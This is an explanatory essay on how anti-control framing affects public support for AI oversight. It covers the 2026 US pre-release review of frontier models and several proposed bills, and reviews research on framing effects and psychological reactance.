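# How anti-control framing shapes public support for AI oversight

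## What the anti-control frame says about AI oversight

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules and checks that outsiders impose on AI developers, such as required testing, reporting, licensing or limits on development. Some opponents say these rules cost too much or will not work. Others say the rules let a government or a few large companies take control of a technology that should stay open to everybody. Scholars of political communication would call this last objection a frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. An anti-control frame presents a restriction as an illegitimate exercise of power, whether or not the charge is true.

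One American policy can be described as either protective or hostile. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Described as protection, the review is a voluntary precaution. Officials get up to 30 days, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), to look for dangerous abilities before criminals can use them.

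The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the same arrangement as control. It wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president "has assumed control over the release of powerful new frontier AI models", with no authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The order stated that it created no mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its public version, and the public lost access to both. On June 26 OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners only, saying the government had asked for the limit. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. In August it reportedly finished the detailed rules for these reviews and kept them secret.

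The two descriptions hardly differ on the facts. They differ in what comes first, a dangerous capability or an unchecked official.

### Frontier AI and the kinds of oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American developers, according to the Center for American Progress. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. A law needs a more stable definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, set the threshold in its July version at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, and let an official raise that number later. The bill addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute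 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

That bill also includes a range of oversight measures, with duties that grow with the size of the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for an independent audit of it every year. Once a developer reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed verifier would have access to its unredacted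 records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge a suspension in court.

Other proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills at the start of December. The MONITOR Act would create a true licence, with no release before approval. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies and let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Congress has passed none of the three, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

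Some AI oversight has no basis in statute. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues described the same date as a deadline that a White House task force had set. The arrangement sounds more like a promise in Stan's account and more like an order in Hashim and colleagues' account.

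A company can also restrict a model without government involvement. Restricted release means that a developer gives a model only to selected users, or to nobody outside the company, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, two months before the order. The opposite extreme is an open-weights release, in which a developer publishes a model's learned parameters so that others can download, run and modify it.

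Whether a restriction comes from a government or a company matters to any complaint about control. A government rule binds every developer within its reach and carries penalties, up to $10 million a day for defying a suspension under the July FRONTIER Act. But courts can review it and voters can replace the people who made it. A company's decision covers only its own model, and users can switch to a competitor if there is one as good, but they have no vote or appeal. The distinction is not always clear in practice. OpenAI formally made its own decision to limit GPT-5.6, but at the government's request and two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. The Stimson Center treats export controls and companies' restricted releases as one problem because both risk "consolidating power in a few companies and U.S. agencies".

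### The four parts of a frame

The standard account of how such descriptions work comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he explained that to frame a situation is to pick out parts of it and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice, find meaning in or remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, which treated certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text need not perform all four.

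Applied to the review of new models before release, the functions separate the two descriptions like this:

| Function | Protection frame | Anti-control frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A new model may help criminals break into vital computer systems | Officials decide in secret who may use a powerful technology |
| Cause | Companies release models before outsiders have checked them | The president has taken a power that Congress never granted |
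| Moral judgment | A company has no right to expose the public to such a danger | Nobody should hold such a power without limits |
| Remedy | Test the model first, and hold it back if it fails | Publish the rules and let courts review them, or end the review |

The remedy people favor depends on how they define the problem. Someone who thinks the problem is the people who run the tests has little use for better tests. Entman stressed that much of a frame's effect also comes from what it omits. A message purely about protection leaves out who decides and how anyone can appeal, and a message purely about control leaves out what the model can do. Entman cites Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock's finding that a majority of survey respondents supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

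Supporters of AI rules sometimes word their messages to head off the complaint about control. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promising that it will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the country ahead in AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" in a statement that Rep. Lieu's office published in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about developers' ability to shut their systems down. Beall presents the restriction as a way to achieve speed, which its opponents value.

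### Four versions of the charge

Opponents do not agree on who is doing the controlling.

In the version about lost liberty, the state takes away something people are entitled to do. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* covered two proposals in early 2025, a Montana bill and a New Hampshire constitutional amendment, meant to protect access to hardware, software and algorithms. Keith Ammon, who introduced the amendment, likened the right to "freedom of the press or the Second Amendment". The remedy is a legal right that requires regulators to justify a restriction before imposing it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said developers would be "innocent until proven guilty".

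In the censorship version of the frame, power over a model is power over what people can read, because chatbots produce language. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity calls a licence for AI a "backhanded attempt to license speech" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, and wonders whether a conservative company's chatbot would get one. The feared controller is an official with political preferences, and the proposed remedy is to deny officials any power over content.

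Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its leading firms, at the public's expense. In this version of the anti-control frame, large companies are the real controllers and the state is their instrument. Americans for Prosperity also makes this charge, warning of "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" in the full title of its article. Altman is the head of OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complained more narrowly and concretely that the big companies had read the government's unpublished review rules while most open-source developers had not. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage. The broader remedies are lighter duties for small developers or no duties for anyone.

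The hoarding charge is that a developer withholds a model to keep power or profit and uses safety as a pretext. Those who make it see the company as the controller and wider access, perhaps through open weights, as the remedy. The Stimson Center comes close to this charge when it argues that restricted access concentrates control over AI in a few firms, but it doubts that Anthropic acted from malice and allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

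Experts can be the controller in any version of the anti-control frame. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Panels of experts would advise on who gets a verifier's licence. People who believe in the right to compute think users should weigh those benefits and risks themselves.

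A remedy for one complaint can leave another unresolved or make it worse. Repealing every federal AI rule would address the complaint about lost liberty, but Anthropic could still restrict a model to chosen customers. A law that forced companies to share their models would end hoarding but give the state more power. Speakers combine the complaints anyway. In the same interview with Pluribus News, Ammon objected to government overreach and warned against "three giant companies controlling the whole space". The combination is politically useful because it can appeal both to people who distrust Washington and to people who distrust Silicon Valley. It also makes the message hard to answer, because a good reply about capture doesn't address a listener's worry about censorship.

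### Support and legitimacy

Public support is the share of people who say they favour a policy. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to make a rule and deserves compliance, even from people who dislike the rule. Defenders of AI oversight tend to cite public support, and polls do usually find majorities for oversight. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, answered the right-to-compute bills by pointing to "poll after poll". He was addressing whether people want rules, not whom they would trust to make them.

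The position of the Center for American Progress shows how far support for AI oversight can diverge from belief in its legitimacy. The Center wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, and it grants that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". But it rejects the present arrangement, in which a president with a record of retaliation holds that power under unpublished rules. It points out that he could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August and asked how officials judge a model's risk, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Gillibrand's office. A voter who reasons this way would tell a pollster that the government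 should be able to stop a dangerous model, but might still disbelieve the government when it stopped one.

People can oppose a policy and still accept the government's authority to set it. Many would vote for a lower tax rate, for example, but think the legislature has every right to set the current one. Obedience alone is weak evidence that someone accepts that authority, however. Sam Altman announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news" but went along with it, and fear of Anthropic's fate could explain his compliance equally well.

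Anti-control messages aim mostly at legitimacy. They can therefore succeed while the headline figure for oversight stays where it was.

### Sincerity, interest and accuracy

Whether a speaker believes an anti-control message, whether the speaker gains from it and whether it is accurate are separate questions. Ammon was also sponsoring a bill to let his state invest public money in bitcoin, and he credited the idea for his amendment to Steve Cobb, who worked for an AI startup. A critic could see an interest in this record, but it fits a sincere libertarian equally well. Neither reading settles whether President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Ammon opposed, really favoured big companies over startups. Entman also noted that communicators make some framing choices without being aware of them.

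Accuracy has to be checked claim by claim. When the Center for American Progress calls the review of new models "voluntary" in name only, it makes at least two claims. The first is that a major release now depends in practice on the government's approval, which OpenAI's own statements about GPT-5.6 support well. The second, that the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests, is harder to establish. According to the Stimson Center, the export controls on Anthropic followed a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which would be a security reason. The same account mentions an earlier public clash over military use of Anthropic's models, so a political motive is a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion.

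Some criticisms also apply only to certain rules. The fear that regulation will crush startups hardly applies to the July FRONTIER Act, whose duties begin at 10²⁶ operations and whose compulsory audits begin at $1 billion in AI spending. ARI, Gastfriend's group, had nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill let the developer decide whether to release a seriously threatening model.

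## How framing changes opinion on a policy

A voter can turn from supporting AI oversight to opposing it without learning a single new fact. The expectancy-value model, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed in the 1970s, gives a simple account of how this happens. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman applied it to framing in *Framing Theory* (2007). An attitude, on this account, is a weighted sum:

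attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

Each value v is how good or bad the policy looks to the person on one consideration, such as safety. Each w is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical voter is considering a rule that makes companies test frontier models before release. She scores the rule from −5 to +5 on three considerations. She expects it to improve safety a lot (+4), reduce freedom a fair amount (−3) and cost a little (−1). The table shows the calculation of her attitude at the start and after two different messages.

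| | Safety | Freedom | Cost | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +4 × 0.6 | −3 × 0.2 | −1 × 0.2 | +1.6 |
| After a message about freedom | +4 × 0.3 | −3 × 0.6 | −1 × 0.1 | −0.7 |
| After an accusation of bad faith | +1 × 0.6 | −3 × 0.2 | −1 × 0.2 | −0.2 |

The message about freedom turns her against the rule by making her care more about who gets to decide. Her beliefs don't change, and she still thinks the rule would make her much safer. When someone accuses the rule's supporters of bad faith and tells her that the tests are a pretext, her priorities stay the same, but she stops expecting the tests to make her much safer. Her overall view of the rule then becomes negative, even though safety is still what she cares about most.

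Either message could be much weaker and still make her oppose the policy. If the weights on safety and cost stay in a three-to-one ratio, she becomes an opponent once the weight on freedom passes about 0.48. With the original weights, she becomes an opponent once the value on safety drops below about 1.3.

The two changes call for different replies from the rule's defenders. Excellent evidence that the tests work might raise the safety score of the voter who now worries about freedom to a perfect +5, but her overall score would still be −0.4. She needs a reason to think that safety matters more here, or that the rule takes less freedom than she feared. The same evidence would probably win back the voter who had come to doubt the tests, because that doubt was her only reason for withdrawing support.

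A message can also introduce a consideration the voter had never thought about. Suppose she hears that the rule favours the biggest AI companies. She scores the rule −4 on that point and gives the point a weight of 0.3, shrinking the other weights in proportion. Her attitude drops from +1.6 to about −0.1. The charge of regulatory capture could have this effect on people who had thought of AI rules only as a matter of safety.

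The arithmetic is a simplified way to keep track of considerations. It assumes that people will trade any consideration against any other, so it fits poorly with someone who thinks the state may never restrict software, whatever the danger. It also gives a score on a continuous scale, while pollsters usually ask for a yes or a no. If the voter's score fell from +1.6 to +0.5, she would still tell a pollster that she favoured the rule.

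### Weights or beliefs?

Political scientists use "framing" to mean two things, as Slothuus points out in a 2008 article on how issue framing affects opinion. Equivalency frames put the same information in different words, such as calling a workforce 95% employed or 5% unemployed, while issue frames stress different aspects of a subject. Anti-control frames are issue frames, as are most of the frames in the experiments below. Responding to an issue frame isn't irrational, because secret official power and dangerous software are separate concerns and a sensible person may care about both.

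*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) is the best-known test of whether such frames work by changing how much weight people give to different considerations. In the first experiment, students watched one of two local television news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Students who saw the free speech story were more willing to let the Klan speak and march, by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale.

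A second experiment examined why the framing had this effect. Nelson and colleagues found that the frames changed how important the students thought public order was, but not how readily ideas about free speech and public order came to mind. The framing therefore did not seem to work by making certain ideas easier to think of. Students under both frames knew that both values were at stake, and the difference in how much they thought public order should count fits a change in weights under the expectancy-value model.

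This is good evidence that reweighting happens, but it doesn't show that reweighting is all that happens. A news story about disorder can also change viewers' beliefs by suggesting that disorder is likely. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus made this objection in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, arguing that the information in a frame changes opinions more than its emphasis does. In his earlier article, Slothuus had taken a middle position. He found that people's political awareness and values affect both how strongly a frame moves them and the process by which it does so. The same message may therefore shift one reader's priorities and another's beliefs.

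Anti-control messages about AI also usually combine a frame with new information. When the Center for American Progress wrote that the president had taken control over the release of frontier models, it asked readers to care about unchecked power, but many of them must also have been learning about the review system for the first time. If an experiment found that such a passage changed opinion, researchers would need further measurements to attribute the effect to the frame rather than to the new information.

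### What happens when people hear both sides

Each participant in the Klan experiment saw only one of the two stories. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault thought this was a strange way to study politics, because political opponents answer each other. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), they described survey experiments in which some people heard one argument, some heard the opposing argument and some heard both.

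One experiment asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. When the question began with the importance of free speech, 85% said yes. When it began with the risk of violence, 45% did. When people heard both arguments, their answers lined up more closely with values they already held, rather than splitting at random or following the last argument they heard. This suggests that the 40-point gap doesn't mean the public has no real opinion. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that competing arguments help people work out which side they are on.

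Chong and Druckman tested competition in more detail in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). One of their experiments concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. They first asked other people to rate the strength of possible arguments. The strong argument in favour was that the proposal would preserve open space, and the strong argument against was that it would raise housing costs. The weak arguments concerned a sense of community and whether voters were competent to decide such a complicated question. Participants then read different combinations of these arguments, some of which repeated an argument.

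Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when the weak one appeared twice, and a weak argument sometimes backfired when paired with a strong opposing one. A second experiment, about an extremist group's right to rally, had similar results. Chong and Druckman concluded, more cautiously than Sniderman and Theriault, that competition changes the influence of frames without removing it, because the side with the better argument still gains.

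"Better" here means more persuasive, and a persuasive frame may still be false or irrelevant. Chong and Druckman make this point in *Framing Theory*, noting that a frame can draw its strength from symbols, endorsements and links to party or ideology. These results therefore suggest only that a persuasive defence of AI oversight would offset a persuasive attack if people hear it. They do not guarantee that an accurate defence would beat an inaccurate attack.

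Conversation, like formal debate, can weaken the effect of framing. For *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people articles about campaign finance reform, some stressing free speech and others the influence of special interests. The articles shifted opinion among people who then talked only with others who had read the same one, but the effect disappeared among those who talked in groups where people had read different articles.

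### How large the effects are

The most useful summary of this literature is *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in experiments where frames competed, which are more realistic.

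Researchers commonly follow the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called a difference between two groups small at about 0.2 standard deviations and medium at about 0.5. If framing had no effect, the average person in the framed group would be more favourable to the policy than 50% of the comparison group. That figure rises to about 58% for a small effect and about 69% for a medium one, so the two groups overlap heavily even when the effect is medium.

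The invented voter helps to explain why competition between frames makes such a difference. Suppose she hears the case for safety and the case for freedom together, and they influence her equally. Her weights might then fall halfway between the first two rows of the table, at 0.45 for safety, 0.4 for freedom and 0.15 for cost, and her attitude would be +0.45. Now suppose that in an experiment, one group of people like her hears only about safety and ends up at +1.6, while another hears only about freedom and ends up at −0.7. The reported effect of 2.3 points would be correct, but it would measure the difference between groups that had each heard only one side. Someone who already knew about one side and then heard the other would move half as far, or 1.15 points.

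That is the main reason one-sided experiments overstate what a frame can do in a public debate, but there are others. Participants have to read a message that most people would scroll past, and they usually give their opinion within minutes. Researchers also tend to choose subjects that participants know little about, because barely formed opinions are easier to change. Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Rune Slothuus tested this last point in *Issue Importance as a Moderator of Framing Effects* (2009) and found large effects on an issue that participants thought unimportant and none on an issue they thought important.

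Real campaign messages have had little measured effect on views of candidates. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In 59 experiments published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed people advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Both studies concern candidates, whom voters can judge by party label, so they probably understate how much a message can change opinion on an unfamiliar rule.

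In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated referendum on immigration in Switzerland. Voters who read issue frames or learned where the parties stood became more attached to the side they already favored, whichever side the message supported. On an issue this heated, an anti-control message would mainly strengthen existing opposition to oversight, and it might even strengthen existing support.

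Whether that pattern is general is disputed. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock examined many survey experiments and found that people of different parties and outlooks usually moved in the same direction, each by a small amount, when they read the same information. The results may differ partly because Coppock mostly studied arguments and evidence, whereas a party's position shows voters which side is theirs. The Swiss voters were also in the middle of a campaign that was hard to avoid. AI oversight is newer to most people and divides the parties less neatly, as criticism of the Trump administration's reviews from both left and right suggests. Opinions on it are therefore probably easier to change than the Swiss voters' were, at least for now.

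Experiments may also miss an effect. Druckman and Leeper (2012) described one way this can happen, which they called pretreatment. If participants have already met a frame in the news, reading it again in an experiment may not change their opinions, even though the frame changed them months before. A null result can then mean either that the message failed or that it had already worked on everyone. An experiment with one article also provides little evidence about the effect of a message that people hear every week for two years.

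During the American health care debate of 2009 and 2010, opponents of President Obama's reform used an unusually vivid anti-control message. They said the reform would set up "death panels", government boards that would decide which patients deserved care. The bill contained no such boards. Daniel Hopkins, in *The Exaggerated Life of Death Panels?* (2018), judged that politicians' rhetoric in that debate had a "limited but real influence" on the public. Amsalem and Zoizner reached a similar conclusion from the experiments. Hopkins's finding comes from a debate with two well-funded sides, months of repetition and an extremely frightening claim.

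### Timing and decay

People rarely hear both sides of a debate at once. Critics may not find their best argument until months after a company announces a restriction. Chong and Druckman studied such gaps in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). One of their two experiments was about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which raises issues much like those in AI oversight. Some messages stressed protection from terrorism and others stressed civil liberties.

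When participants read the opposing messages together, the messages neutralised each other, as in the earlier work. When days or weeks passed between the messages, most people gave more weight to the one they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The order of the messages could therefore determine whether people supported or opposed the law.

The exception was participants whom Chong and Druckman prompted to consider, as they read each statement, how it affected their support for the law. They held on to their initial opinions and gave later messages less weight than earlier ones. In a separate experiment on the timing of replies, reported in *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman again found that the best strategy depends on the audience. People motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tend to defend those opinions against a counter-frame, a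 competing frame offered in answer to an earlier one.

A defender of oversight can't choose one time to reply that suits both audiences. An early reply is largely wasted on people who pay little attention, since they will have forgotten it by the time of a vote or a poll. But people who follow the subject and like to have a view may make up their minds before a late reply reaches them.

Framing effects may also fade less outside the laboratory than these experiments imply, because people choose what they read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) criticized most framing research for looking at a single point in time and using a captive audience. Their own experiment, on government health insurance, ran over several sessions and let some participants choose which articles to read. The first frame influenced these participants most. They sought out more information that agreed with it, rejected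 later frames that opposed it, and ended up about as firm in their views as people whom the researchers had made to read the early frame several times.

This result complicates the idea that competition between frames cancels their effects. Opposing frames offset each other in a person who hears both, but a public debate with two sides doesn't guarantee that anybody does. If one group of voters first learns about AI oversight as a defence against criminals and another first learns about it as a seizure of power, and each then chooses what to read accordingly, the national average might hardly change while the two groups' opinions diverge. Each group would then be in roughly the same position as participants who saw only one frame in the older experiments, but for longer. Those experiments therefore overstate the effect of framing less for people who mostly encounter one view than for people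 who encounter a mixture.

### Who is speaking

In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman tested whether a frame's effect depends on who presents it. He had students read a statement about government help for the poor that stressed either humanitarian concerns or the expense. He told some that it came from Colin Powell, a retired general whom most Americans respected, and others that it came from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. The choice of frame affected students' opinions only when the statement was attributed to Powell.

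Druckman repeated the test using an article about a Klan rally, attributed to either *The New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Again the frame worked only when it came from the source that participants found credible. He took this as evidence that people treat frames as advice. They rely on people they trust to tell them which considerations matter, and ignore people who seem uninformed or unconcerned with telling the truth.

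In the expectancy-value model, a distrusted speaker would not change the weights. The hypothetical voter might read a fierce attack on AI testing, notice that it came from a source she thought worthless, and stay at +1.6. But the students agreed unusually closely on how credible Powell and Springer were, and few people in the AI debate are judged so uniformly. A free-market think tank, for example, is credible to some voters and suspect to others.

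Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, studied how a source's credibility depends on who is listening. They compared frames from sources that shared an identity with the audience to frames from sources that didn't, and concluded that the match was an important factor in framing. A similar effect may explain why a complaint about presidential control over AI could persuade liberal readers if it came from the Center for American Progress but not if it came from Americans for Prosperity. But when Hartman and Weber gave people competing frames at the same time, the results were mixed and supported their predictions about matching less well.

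## Reactance and suspicion of motives

Calling a rule a form of control can make people furious, which complaints about its cost rarely do. It can also make them doubt the motives of whoever defends the rule. Psychologists attribute the anger to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, often by rejecting the message or rule that threatens it. They attribute the doubt to suspicion of an ulterior motive. For the hypothetical voter in the expectancy-value model, reactance would mainly raise the weight she gives to freedom, and suspicion would mainly lower her belief that testing makes her safer.

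### How a threat to freedom becomes resistance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes it as a sequence. A person has a freedom, which is something she knows she may do and feels able to do. Anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise is a threat. The threat arouses reactance, more strongly the more she values the freedom, and reactance drives her to restore it. She may do what the rule forbids. If she can't, she may come to like the forbidden thing more, watch other people do it, attack whoever made the threat, or deny that there was ever a problem.

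In one of Brehm's early experiments, participants rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Michael Mazis and colleagues found a similar effect in the early 1970s, when Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Shoppers there had a higher opinion of phosphate detergents than shoppers in Tampa, which had no ban. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found in *Vaccination policy reactance* that reactance to vaccine mandates could also make people less willing to take other precautions.

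People who had used Fable before the export controls of June 2026 lost what Brehm would call a freedom. Reactance theory predicts that some of them would want the model more afterwards, and that others would get angry at the Commerce Department or decide that Fable had never been dangerous. An anti-control message makes the last two responses easier because it gives people someone to blame and a reason to doubt the danger.

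### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Researchers therefore inferred it from its presumed effects, and Reynolds-Tylus notes that it became too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tried to fix this in 2005 with two experiments, one about flossing and one about student drinking. Participants read a message that threatened their freedom either a lot or a little. They rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and wrote down what they had been thinking. Assistants then removed emotions and irrelevant remarks from the written thoughts and counted the negative ones that remained.

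Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, counter-arguing alone, the two working separately, and the two so intertwined that their effects can't be separated. The intertwined account fitted best, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. Stephen Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the order of events with 955 people who received advice. Brehm's order, in which people sense a threat before they react, fitted better than the alternatives.

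The effects of forceful language are modest. In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), Zixi Li and Jingyuan Jolie Shi pooled 33 studies and found that forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Converted to Cohen's d, the correlation with anger implies that the average reader of a forceful message would be angrier than about 67% of the people who read a milder one. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If forceful wording affected persuasion only through anger, its correlation with persuasion would be about −0.05 (0.21 × −0.23). The average reader of the milder message would then be more persuaded than about 54% of those who read the forceful one. Even this may overstate the effect, because people who disliked the advice from the start would be both angrier and harder to persuade.

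*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and also found that results vary a lot between experiments. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), that analysis left out topics such as organ donation, where the benefit goes to other people. AI rules are closer to organ donation than to flossing in this respect, and the evidence that forceful language provokes resistance is weaker for organ donation. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance in Opt-Out Organ Donation Campaigns*, an experiment with about 1,350 people, forceful language raised the average rating of threat only from 2.09 to 2.26 and had no significant effect on counter-arguing.

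Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported in 2019 that hearing about the scientific consensus on climate change provoked reactance in people who doubted it, especially Republicans. *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) describes an attempt to replicate this with 6,301 American adults, which found no such effect. Telling people that experts think frontier AI is dangerous is therefore unlikely to provoke reactance by itself, though telling them what they may no longer do is riskier. Some audiences may also react more strongly than others to a given subject. In the two experiments in *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by pro-environmental appeals, whatever images the appeals used. Both the left and the right complain about control over AI, so the same divide may not appear there.

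Nearly all these experiments test whether a speaker who orders people about annoys them. In an anti-control message, by contrast, a critic tells the audience that somebody else is ordering them about. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) came closer to that situation. Participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies unless something drew attention to the restriction and they weren't too mentally busy to think about it. A critic draws attention to the restriction, so an attentive audience might turn against a rule that it would otherwise have accepted without much thought.

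It is also unclear what years of such messages would do. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed "reactive spiral", in which one threat leaves people more sensitive to the next. It also describes experiments on a decoy effect, in which people vent their irritation on one message and then resist the following one less. A series of AI controversies could therefore make the public either more or less reactive over time.

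### Rules that people might still escape

Critics usually attack a rule before it exists, and the timing may help them. Reactance research suggests that people fight restrictions, while other research suggests that they rationalise them, or talk themselves into seeing them in a good light. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to reconcile these findings in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*. They proposed that people rationalise a restriction that is certain but fight one that they may still avoid.

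In one experiment, 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some read nothing more. Others also read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the expert advice, those told the law was certain supported lower limits more, and those told it was probable supported them less. Only the students who drove frequently showed these effects.

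The second experiment tested how 258 Americans responded to a ban on using a phone while driving. When the ban was certain, they played down how much they cared about using a phone at the wheel. When officials might still vote it down, even if that was quite unlikely, they cared more than people who had read about no ban. Half of the participants read the same material about India instead, and for them the certainty of the ban made no significant difference. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that people took the possibility of opposition as a sign that the ban was a bad idea.

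The speed-limit experiment was small, with about 25 students in each group, and its overall reactance effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The phone experiment gave clearer results, but a later replication cast doubt on part of the theory behind rationalisation. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, especially if they did it freely. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, in most cases against their own views. Having a real choice about it made no significant difference to their attitudes afterwards. Attitudes changed with or without free choice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held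 Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. This makes Laurin and her co-authors' account of why people rationalise less secure than their account of when they do, but it doesn't refute them, because they also drew on research about people's tendency to defend existing arrangements.

*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm, 2025) provides better evidence on the timing, combining survey data from 49,674 people with six experiments. The European survey covered workplace smoking bans, as Reynolds explains in *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025). Opposition was stronger in countries that planned a ban for the coming year, and dropped considerably in countries that were introducing one. In an experiment with 719 people, those who imagined a future 30% tax on cars, alcohol or meat were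 angrier at the government than those who imagined that the tax already existed.

Another 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work. If the ban was still to come, they thought more about what they personally would lose and less about what society would gain. In the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), Böhm attributes this to people focusing on freedom, habit and comfort when a government announces a rule, and less so once it is in place. In a final experiment, Granulo and his colleagues reduced anger about the driving ban before it took effect by telling people that it was meant to improve health and safety and reduce emissions.

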